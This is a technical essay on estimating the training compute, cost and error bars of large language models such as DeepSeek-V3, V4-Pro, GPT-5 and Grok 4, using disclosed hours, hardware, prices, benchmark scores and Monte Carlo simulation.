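DeepSeek said in the V3 technical report that its cost figure for the model covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Many later accounts left out that qualification, and the figure became famous as the cost of a frontier model.

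Casper and colleagues call the accounting "myopic" because it omits the training of R1. They conclude that the actual cost was much greater than $6 million but don't estimate it. The cost of training R1 doesn't justify "much greater" by itself. R1's reasoning training would add about $2 million if it took about 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining, as Epoch AI estimated for R1-Zero, and ran at half the utilization.

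Experiments and hardware make a much larger difference. The table applies this section's ratios and the $40,000 all-in price of an H800 to V3.

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.6 million |
| Final run plus R1's reasoning training | about $8 million |
| All compute for the project, at 1.2 to 4 times the final run | $7–22 million |
| V3's portion of a research programme, using the three companies' shares | $25–58 million |
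| Buying the 2,048 H800s, with servers and networking | $82 million |

DeepSeek's number is a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting chips and repeating the run, but it doesn't include what a company needs to spend before it can train such a model.

V3 was still cheap by the same narrow measure. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour, or 11 times as much as V3. This kind of comparison is the right way to judge whether DeepSeek trained more cheaply than its rivals, because V3's $5.6 million covers one run, while OpenAI's $5 billion covers a year of research.

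### A budget for repeating V4-Pro

The budget is for a company that wants to train its own version of V4-Pro, perhaps on different data. Suppose the company already has a complete, working recipe, including the data mixture and post-training settings, which is more than DeepSeek has published. A company that only wants to use the model doesn't need the recipe, since the weights are free to download.

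The company can skip the experiments used to choose the design, including tests of ideas that didn't work. It doesn't have to compare attention methods, test different numbers of experts, or train a series of small models to find the best size and learning rate.

A developer that already has a training recipe still needs trial runs, because software that works on one cluster may fail or run slowly on another. Adapting it can take a lot of work. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly had difficulty moving its training framework from Nvidia to Huawei chips. A large run can also fail for reasons that the recipe doesn't cover.

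The budget below uses the November 2026 median reserved price of $3.26 per GPU-hour, which gives $25 million for pretraining and $9 million for post-training. The other entries are assumptions, given for a cautious case and a lean case in which nearly everything works the first time.

| Item | Lean | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, with post-training | $34 million | $34 million |
| Trial runs | $4 million | $6 million |
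| One pretraining run abandoned halfway | – | $13 million |
| Post-training repeated once | – | $9 million |
| Generating one trillion tokens of synthetic data | $1 million | $3 million |
| **Compute subtotal** | **$39 million** | **$65 million** |
| Staff for one year | $10 million | $33 million |
| **Total** | **$49 million** | **$98 million** |

The lean case sets trial runs at 14% of pretraining, the same proportion as GPT-3's smaller versions. The cautious case uses 25%, about what it would take to train a model the size of V4-Flash first. Synthetic data costs $1 million if the chips generate text at 10% utilization and $3 million at 3%. The staff figures assume 30 or 100 full-time employees at $330,000 each. Crashes and restarts within a successful run aren't listed separately because the GPU-hours already allow for them.

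The budget's largest omission is the cost of obtaining data, which Cottier and colleagues also left out. A compute multiplier can't capture this cost because, as Casper and colleagues note, data written by people is expensive but takes no compute. A company that licenses books or hires experts to write and grade answers could spend a large sum that isn't reflected in its GPU-hours. The budget also assumes that the company can rent a suitable cluster at the median reserved price. At Lambda's cluster prices, the final run alone would cost $58 to $65 million.

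### Do followers pay only a fraction?

This budget covers 1.1 to 1.9 times the compute of the final run. A developer whose final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of its research compute would have spent $151 million to $356 million at the same prices, so the follower would pay 11% to 43% as much. If the original developer needed only 2.2 times the compute of the final run, it would have spent $75 million, and the follower would pay 52% to 87% as much. A follower's savings therefore depend mostly on how much of the original research was necessary to produce the recipe.

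Spending data could show whether real followers save this much. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumors, or train on the outputs of better models, and so should devote a larger share of its research compute to final runs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models, and MiniMax has the highest share of the three companies. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. It is also indirect, because both companies were developing their own models rather than repeating a known recipe.

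OPT-175B is a closer match. Its developers set out to replicate a model whose design OpenAI had already described, and still spent about twice the cost of the largest run, slightly above the cautious case here. A follower with only a published description should probably budget for at least that much compute. The lean case is realistic only for a team that has the original code, data and settings, or has trained a similar model before.

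## Estimating when the developer withholds parameters, tokens or hardware

DeepSeek published V4-Pro's active parameters and token count, so the remaining uncertainty about its pretraining compute is in details such as attention. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number. An estimator then has to start from other evidence, such as chip-hours, satellite images of a data center, a price list or a remark at a launch event. The resulting estimates vary widely in reliability, mostly because some require many more guesses.

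### Hours published, tokens withheld

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight mixture-of-experts models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters, 5.13 billion of them active, and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. OpenAI gives the size of the training data only as "trillions of tokens".

The hours are enough for a cost estimate, which is $4.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. To estimate the tokens, an estimator can run the 6ND rule backwards. At 40% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak,

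$$D \approx \frac{(2.1 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40}{6 \times (5.13 \times 10^{9})} \approx 97 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

This is about three times V4-Pro's token count, probably because the assumed 40% utilization is too high. Large dense models can reach 40%, but gpt-oss-120b has 128 small experts in each layer and uses only four per token, so its chips do little arithmetic relative to the data they move.

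A measured speed is better than an assumed utilization. Nvidia's *Performance* reports tests in which H100s pretrained this model in 16-bit arithmetic at 5,984 tokens per second each. At that speed, OpenAI's run of 2.1 million GPU-hours (7.56 billion GPU-seconds) would have processed 45 trillion tokens. Nvidia's *GPT OSS 120B* records a much lower speed from a basic check that the training software works, and Nvidia's *Performance Summary* lists a higher one from more heavily optimized code.

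| Assumed speed | Tokens per second per GPU | Tokens in 2.1 million hours | FLOP (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of 8-bit peak | 25,700 | 194 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 12,900 | 97 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Nvidia, optimized code | 7,626 | 58 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Nvidia, main benchmark | 5,984 | 45 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Nvidia, basic check | 1,966 | 15 trillion | 4.6 × 10²³ |

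The compute estimates differ by a factor of 13, even though OpenAI published both the hours and the active parameters.

The figure of 97 trillion is best treated as an upper bound on the pretraining tokens. OpenAI lists the hours under "Pretraining" but says the "training run" required them, so they may include reinforcement learning. Crashes and restarts also took up some of the time, and attention adds operations that 6ND leaves out. Each of these would make the true token count lower than 97 trillion.

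On GB300s, Nvidia's 8-bit test of this model ran 1.7 times as fast as an earlier 16-bit test. The same speedup on H100s would raise the estimate from 45 trillion tokens to 77 trillion, which is still below the bound of 97 trillion. OpenAI's own software may be faster than Nvidia's, but in 16-bit it would have to be more than twice as fast to reach the bound.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful check on the method because its token count is public. Its 2.664 million GPU-hours at 40% of the 16-bit peak imply 17.1 trillion tokens, 16% more than the true 14.8 trillion. Using 40% of the 8-bit peak instead would give 34 trillion, more than twice the true number.

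Borrowing a token count from a related model is risky. gpt-oss-20b has 70% as many active parameters as gpt-oss-120b, but its training took just over a tenth of the GPU-hours. If utilization was the same for both, OpenAI trained the smaller model on only about a seventh as many tokens.

### Cluster and duration known

If the developer doesn't publish GPU-hours, an estimator can multiply the number of chips by the length of the run. According to leaked data that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That is about 57 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean the chips averaged 33% of their peak 16-bit throughput. That is ordinary for a large run, so the three estimates are at least consistent with each other.

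GPT-4.5's training compute is harder to estimate because the number of chips is itself an estimate, based on satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate. Epoch AI's 10th to 90th percentile ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI thinks the run probably began in May and ended in September, so it could have lasted from about 93 to 152 days, depending on the exact dates.

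The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, or 185 million GPU-hours. At 35% of the 16-bit peak,

$$(185 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.35 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

Using the low ends of both ranges gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and using the high ends gives 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated the cost in dollars directly from GPU-hours because it had better evidence about the cluster and duration than about the FLOP.

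The method assumes that the training run used all of the site's chips from start to finish, and no others. Satellite images can show how much cooling and power equipment a site has, but not how many of its chips were used to train one model. Part of the cluster may have run experiments or served customers, and some chips may have arrived partway through the run. Either would make the estimate too high. It would be too low if OpenAI had also used chips at another site.

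### Size guessed from price and speed

Outsiders have little direct evidence about the hardware used in the final training run of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They can try to infer the model's size from what OpenAI charges for it and how quickly it answers.

Reading a token takes two FLOP per active parameter. If OpenAI doesn't sell below cost, the price of an input token therefore limits the number of active parameters:

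$$N \le \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{useful FLOP per dollar}}{2}$$

GPT-5's launch price for non-urgent batch requests was about $0.625 per million input tokens. An H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of its 8-bit peak does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per dollar. At that rate, OpenAI could run a model with up to about 445 billion active parameters without losing money on compute. A model with 100 billion would cost $0.14 per million tokens to run, leaving a margin of 78%. Both sizes are compatible with the price, so choosing between them requires guessing OpenAI's profit margin.

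A model's speed also puts an upper limit on its parameter count. When a mixture-of-experts model serves many users at once, the chips have to read nearly all of its experts from memory at every step. Eight H100s can together read 26.8 trillion bytes per second. At 50 steps per second, they can read at most 536 billion bytes per step, enough for 536 billion 8-bit parameters or about 1.1 trillion 4-bit ones.

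This limits total parameters, while training compute depends on active ones. The ratio of total to active parameters is about 6 for gpt-oss-20b, 23 for gpt-oss-120b and 33 for V4-Pro, so a model with a trillion parameters could have between 30 and 170 billion active. A fast model isn't necessarily small, because the developer can spread it over more chips or use software that produces several tokens per step.

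The token count has to be estimated from comparable models. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion, which suggests at least 30 trillion for GPT-5. However, guessing V4-Pro's token count from its predecessor, V3, would have given less than half the right number. The table shows what different guesses imply for GPT-5, with post-training expressed as a percentage of pretraining FLOP.

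| Active parameters | Tokens | Post-training | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 10% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 billion | 30 trillion | 100% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 billion | 50 trillion | 67% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 250 billion | 97 trillion | 10% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a reasonable central guess. Pretraining with 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would take only 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rest has to come from more tokens or a very large post-training stage. At 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 40 million H100-hours and cost $80 million at $2 an hour.

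The claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is more certain than the estimate of GPT-5's compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the claim is very likely true, and even the largest guess for GPT-5 in the table is below the central estimate for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's explanation is that new reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain could match one that costs $200 million to pretrain, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

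An estimate based on a model's price can be too low if the company sells cheaply to win customers, or too high if it charges far more than its costs because it has no close rival. If a larger model wrote synthetic training text for GPT-5, GPT-5's price and speed could not be used to estimate the compute that went into that larger model.

### Company statements about scale

xAI has not published Grok 4's parameters or tokens, but it has made several statements about how much it scaled up training. xAI wrote that it used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times as much compute as before. It also reported a sixfold improvement in compute efficiency. At the launch, according to R&D World, Elon Musk described Grok 4 as having "100 times more training than Grok 2".

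Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about the resources behind Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled them up. It then estimated the cost in two ways, first from a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour and then by adding up hardware depreciation and electricity. Both gave $490 million. The agreement supports the hourly price but doesn't test the number of hours, because both calculations use the same 246 million.

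A separate Epoch AI summary puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, the two figures imply a utilization of

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{(246 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14})} \approx 57\%$$

of the 16-bit peak. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both reached 35%. Reinforcement learning normally lowers the average, so 57% is suspiciously high for a model that had so much of it.

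Training in 8-bit could explain the figure if Grok 4 is a dense model. In Nvidia's 8-bit tests on 1,024 H100s, Llama 3.1 405B reached 784 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 79% of the 16-bit peak, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 34%. These tests were short and didn't include the failures that occur in long runs.

Estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $490 million can both be right only if training was unusually efficient. At $2 per chip-hour, $490 million buys about 246 million chip-hours, which would produce 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at that utilization would take about 400 million chip-hours and cost $800 million. Anyone who quotes the two estimates together is assuming the higher efficiency, probably without realizing it.

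xAI's launch presentation implied that reinforcement learning had matched pretraining, but whether it meant equal FLOP or equal GPU-time is disputed. Reinforcement learning involves generating text, which uses chips inefficiently, so it would perform far fewer FLOP than pretraining in the same GPU-time. Some outside analysts estimate a fivefold difference because xAI charged five times as much for Grok 4's output tokens as for its input tokens. Prices are weak evidence for that figure, but reinforcement learning surely performs fewer FLOP per GPU-hour than pretraining.

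The two readings give different totals. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4 used that much compute for pretraining and the same number of FLOP for reinforcement learning, its total would be 9.2 × 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning instead matched pretraining only in GPU-time and performed a fifth as many FLOP per GPU-hour, the total would be 5.5 × 10²⁶, close to Epoch AI's figure.

GPU-time is the more plausible reading, but it makes the problem with the hours worse. Doing 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in half of the 246 million hours, or 123 million, would take 105% of the 16-bit peak, which is impossible. In 8-bit, it would take 52% of the peak, compared with 40% in Nvidia's test of Llama. Either Grok 3's compute was lower than the figure in Epoch AI's list, or Grok 4 took many more hours. Transformer reports outside estimates of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for xAI's largest run, but calls the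 upper figure dubious.

Musk's "100 times" can't refer to FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a hundred times that would be 3 × 10²⁷. At 35% utilization, 200,000 H100s would need about 500 days to do that much computation. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 17 times its estimate for Grok 2, and multiplying that by xAI's sixfold efficiency gain gives about 100. Musk may have meant something like that, but xAI hasn't explained the number.

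Remarks about cost or relative size can be more useful if the starting point is sound. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used that to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, that much compute would cost $18 million to $161 million, a wider range than Anthropic's remark implies.

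Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Forty percent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, because it assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as the company's earlier, weaker model. The percentage may have been accurate, but Inflection AI would have had to guess GPT-4's compute to calculate it.

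### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

When there is no usable information about size, data or hardware, an estimator can still ask how well the model performs on standard tests. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI uses this relationship as follows:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that predicts the score from the compute.
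3. Use each curve in reverse to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results across benchmarks.

A simple version of the curve, with s as the score between 0 and 1, gives

$$\log_{10} C = m + \frac{1}{k} \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here m is the logarithm of the compute at which a model scores 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. With invented values of m = 25 and k = 2, a score of 50% corresponds to 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the score from 50% to 51% increases the estimate by 5%, but raising it from 95% to 96% increases the estimate by 31%. The method becomes unreliable on benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved, because a few badly written questions could change the estimate substantially.

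To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models one at a time and estimated it from the others.

| Hidden model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

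The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is surprisingly accurate for a method that uses no information about the training run. But the test covers only models whose developers disclosed their compute, and closed models may differ from them in ways that affect the scores.

Efficient training is the most obvious source of error. A developer with better data or a better design gets higher scores from the same compute, so the curve overestimates the compute used. Epoch AI partly corrects for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was still nearly five times too high. The same proportional error would put V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 4.5 × 10²⁵, more than Llama 3.1 405B used.

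The problem gets worse as training methods improve. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google had released it later than the other models, so its scores would probably have led to an overestimate of its compute. Epoch AI also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher partly because they spend more compute on each answer. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method suits few of them. Distillation and practice on benchmark-like questions can also inflate scores.

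Estimates from benchmark scores can also be too low, as with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently from benchmark scores. Its training cluster and duration imply 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3.6 times as much. The hardware estimate deserves more weight here because it uses physical evidence about this particular model. GPT-4.5 may have scored lower than its compute would predict, which a method based on scores can't detect.

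Using the method's results to study how compute affects performance is also circular, because the estimates already assume that higher scores mean more compute. Epoch AI tells users of its database to leave these estimates out of such analyses.

Legal thresholds have a similar problem. Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability because it is easier to measure. If an estimator infers the compute from benchmark scores, the threshold in effect becomes a capability test with an extra source of error. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to search for candidates for its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It identified 33 such models and could not rule out another 22.

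### The flagship models of 2026

There appears to be no public estimate with documented inputs for the training compute or cost of the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude Fable. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, but a larger run may have taken place without leaving enough evidence for an estimate.

Trends and forecasts can't replace the missing figures. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. But Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP was unlikely before 2027, because it would tie up too many of a company's chips. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but it made that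 forecast before GPT-6 came out.

An estimator can calculate how much compute a given cluster could supply. In 90 days, 200,000 H100s would produce 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 1.2 × 10²⁷ at 40% of their 8-bit peak. Either way, renting them at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $864 million. An estimate for a particular model also requires evidence that its developer used such a cluster for that long, and no such evidence is public for the 2026 flagships.

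## Working out the error bars

An error in any input changes the estimated cost by the same factor, so estimators state ranges as factors. An input that is uncertain by a factor of 2 could be half the assumed value or double it.

### Combining the factors

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one input gives no clue about mistakes in the others, an estimator squares the logarithm of each factor, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts back:

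$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + \cdots}$$

The table works through an example with four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Factor either way | Logarithm | Square | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 18% |
| Tokens | 2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 52% |
| Utilization | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 18% |
| Price | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 12% |

The squares add up to 0.92 and their square root is 0.96, so the combined factor is about 2.6. A central estimate of $20 million would have a range of roughly $8 million to $52 million. If each input range is a 90% interval, meaning the estimator believes it has a 90% chance of containing the true value, then the combined range is also approximately a 90% interval.

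Squaring gives the least certain input most of the weight. Learning the exact price would reduce the factor only from 2.6 to 2.5, but learning the exact token count would reduce it to 1.9.

Percentage error bars work only for small errors. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the carbon emissions from training thousands of open models by a similar chain of multiplications. It combined percentage errors by the same square-root rule and got a total of 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 40%. Applied to the four inputs in the table, the same formula would give plus or minus 129%, which implies the cost could be negative.

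### When the inputs err together

Multiplying the four factors gives 6.3, which would put the range around $20 million at $3 million to $126 million. That is far too wide if the inputs are independent. Each input has a 5% chance of falling outside its interval in the direction that raises the cost, so the chance that all four do is about one in 160,000.

But 6.3 is the right factor if a single cause drives all four errors. If the logarithms of the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.3. Errors can be correlated when, for example, someone estimates a closed model's size from a rival model's. They will probably use the rival's token count too, so a bad choice of rival makes both estimates wrong.

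Errors can also offset each other. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on B300s rather than H800s, the run took less than half the GPU-hours in the central estimate, but each hour cost more. An estimator should check whether two apparently separate estimates share an input. Epoch AI's two cost estimates for Grok 4 agreed partly because both used the same GPU-hour figure.

### Ranges at three levels of disclosure

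The table below applies the square-root rule to three models, using a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that is uncertain by a factor of 1.4. The other input ranges are judgements.

| What the developer published | Example | FLOP | Cost of the final run | Main source of uncertainty in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, tokens and GPU-hours | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3–3.9 × 10²⁴ (pretraining) | $4–8 million | Price |
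| Parameters and tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.1–1.35 × 10²⁵ | $11–40 million | Utilization |
| Almost nothing | GPT-5 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | $17–380 million | Active parameters |

For V3, the published hours make utilization irrelevant to the cost, and only the price is left to guess.

V4-Pro's FLOP count is uncertain by only about ±10%, well inside the EU's 30% tolerance. Its cost is much less certain. Utilization could differ from 35% by a factor of 1.5. That factor is a compromise between the 30–50% range that Epoch AI calls typical and the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues give. Post-training could change the total GPU-hours by a factor of about 1.4. Combined with the uncertainty in price, these give a factor of 1.9 either side of the central $21 million estimate, or roughly $11–40 million. If DeepSeek published the GPU-hours, the range would shrink to $15–29 million. *DeepSeek-V4*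 has no section on training cost, although the company's paper on its R1 reasoning model does.

The range for GPT-5 is based on assumed errors of a factor of 3 in active parameters, 2 in tokens, 1.5 in the FLOP that post-training adds, and 2 in utilization. When the errors are combined by adding the squares of their logarithms, the guess about active parameters contributes about half of the sum.

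Evidence about hardware can narrow the range even when the developer discloses very little. For GPT-4.5, multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, duration and price gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. The square-root rule gives a narrower range of $205 million to $750 million. Epoch AI's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the square-root result is an 80% interval. Raising its factor of 1.9 to the power 1.28 converts it to a 90% interval of about $170 million to $900 million.

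### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence classes.

| Class | 90% interval | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | The developer reports the figures, or an estimator can calculate them with at most a modest assumption, such as a typical utilization |
| Likely | 10 times either way | A missing detail could change the result several times over |
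| Speculative | 31 times either way | The estimate rests almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported inputs |

The three intervals are half an order of magnitude, one order, and one and a half orders. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, falls into the middle class. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix units, and these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate because it knows the model's training duration and hardware only from secondhand reports.

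The confidence class describes whichever is least certain of training compute, parameters and dataset size, so it can greatly overstate the uncertainty in compute. A factor of 31 around Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 gives an upper limit of 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but 25,000 A100s running at their full 16-bit peak for 100 days could do only 6.7 × 10²⁵. Unless the leaked cluster size is badly wrong, the top of that interval is impossible.

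The classes are also coarse. V4-Pro meets the criteria for Confident, which would allow a range of 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its published design supports a much narrower range. The classes are most useful for deciding which models to leave out of a comparison.

Error bars on training compute don't cover dollar cost, but an estimator can extend them. If the errors are independent, adding uncertainty factors of 1.5 for utilization and 1.4 for price widens a factor of 3 in compute to 3.4 in cost, and a factor of 10 to 10.6. When the FLOP count is that uncertain, better price data hardly improves the cost estimate.

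### Simulating the cost

Denain and Wu needed the total cost of all the models a company had released, and the square-root rule works for products but not for sums. They instead used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each of the 50,000 runs uses random values for the utilization, the price and any missing FLOP counts to calculate the cost of every model, then adds up the costs. The spread of the 50,000 totals gives the interval.

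| Input | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 35% |
| Utilization in reinforcement learning | 1% | 10% |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Utilization and price follow log-normal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This keeps both above zero and makes each as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it. A fifth of the draws fall outside the limits.

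Simulating the sum also avoids the common mistake of adding up the central estimates for several models, which usually gives a total that is too low. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail that pulls its average above its median. For a model whose cost is uncertain by a factor of 10, the average is 2.7 times the median.

The most important design choice is to apply one utilization and one price to all the models in each draw. Denain and Wu treat these inputs as conditions of the market or the period, so if GPUs were expensive that year, they were expensive for every model the company trained. With a separate draw for each model, high and low values would largely cancel in the total. For ten equally expensive models, each with a utilization uncertain by a factor of 1.5, separate draws would make the total look uncertain by a factor of only 1.14, while a shared draw keeps it at 1.5.

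In the published results, MiniMax's share without its video models is 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, or a factor of 1.9 either way. The ranges for pretraining utilization and price alone would produce a factor of 2.0 for a single model, so adding up several models barely narrowed the interval. Sharing one draw across a company's models makes sense for price, because a company rents most of its chips under a few contracts. It is less convincing for utilization, which can differ a lot between a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same cluster, so the true interval may be somewhat narrower.

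The table's range for reinforcement learning comes from the appendix and is lower than the 5% to 20% in the main text. The geometric midpoints are 3.2% and 10%, so each operation takes about three times as many GPU-hours under the appendix's range. If V4-Pro's post-training took 10% as many operations as its pretraining, using the lower midpoint would raise post-training from 2.7 million to 8.6 million GPU-hours and the cost of the whole run from $21 million to $33 million.

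Cottier and colleagues ran a similar simulation for owned hardware. Their 90% interval for the cost of buying a GPU cluster is 0.5 to 2 times the estimate. The interval for amortized hardware and energy is wider, at 0.3 to 4 times, because that cost also depends on the chip-hours, which they consider accurate only within a factor of 3. For GPT-4, the intervals are $400 million to $1.6 billion for the cluster and $12 million to $160 million for the training run. The intervals are wider for Google's TPUs, whose unit cost is uncertain by a factor of 4.

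### Errors that push in one direction

A simulation shows how far random errors could move the result, but no number of draws will reveal a bias, which pushes estimates in the same direction every time.

Several common shortcuts make estimates too low. Leaving out post-training lowers V4-Pro's central cost estimate by about a quarter. The 6ND rule leaves out attention, and an MFU that the developer measured while training ran smoothly leaves out the hours lost to crashes.

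List prices, by contrast, can make the cost estimate too high. Cottier and colleagues asked several cloud providers for quotes and found that real prices could be substantially lower than advertised. By default, they used the advertised rate for a three-year commitment, even for developers who probably committed for less time, because it was closest to what a developer would pay on average.

Errors in opposite directions can offset each other and go unnoticed. An estimator who left out V4-Pro's post-training and used the advertised H100 price from October 2026, $3.53 an hour, would get $28 million. Including post-training and using the $2.74 an hour that customers were paying gives $29 million. The totals nearly match, but anyone who then corrected only the price in the first estimate would get a total that is too low.

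If the direction of a bias is clear, it is best to correct the central estimate before setting a range around it. Wang and colleagues do this by multiplying their estimates for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5 to cover routing and other overheads. Part of their evidence is that Meta measured 160 teraFLOP/s per A100 for a dense model and 115 for a mixture-of-experts model. The V4-Pro estimate doesn't need this correction because it uses the utilization from V3, which is also a mixture-of-experts model.

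Testing a method against itself won't expose a bias either, because an error common to both estimates wouldn't show up. Wang and colleagues hid some of the details they had about certain models and estimated the emissions again. In 90% of cases, the new estimates were within a factor of about 1.2 of the originals when only some details were missing, and within a factor of about 2 when nearly all were. This is a useful measure of how much the missing details matter.

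### Scoring an estimate of DeepSeek-R1

Developers seldom publish a cost after outsiders have estimated it, so few estimates can be checked. The best example is R1, which DeepSeek built from V3's base model and released in January 2025 without giving its cost. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Ege Erdil estimated the cost of the added training at about $1 million. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, and its supplementary material revealed the cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

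Erdil inferred the number of training steps and the average answer length, about 4,000 tokens, from DeepSeek's charts. Erdil took the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. But the updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 32 questions per step with 16 answers each. R1-Zero in the table is the first reasoning model DeepSeek trained while developing R1.

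| Quantity | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figure | Estimate divided by DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps for R1-Zero | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 | 128 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |
| Cost of training R1-Zero | about $1 million | $202,000 | 5 |
| Cost of all training after V3 | about $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 |

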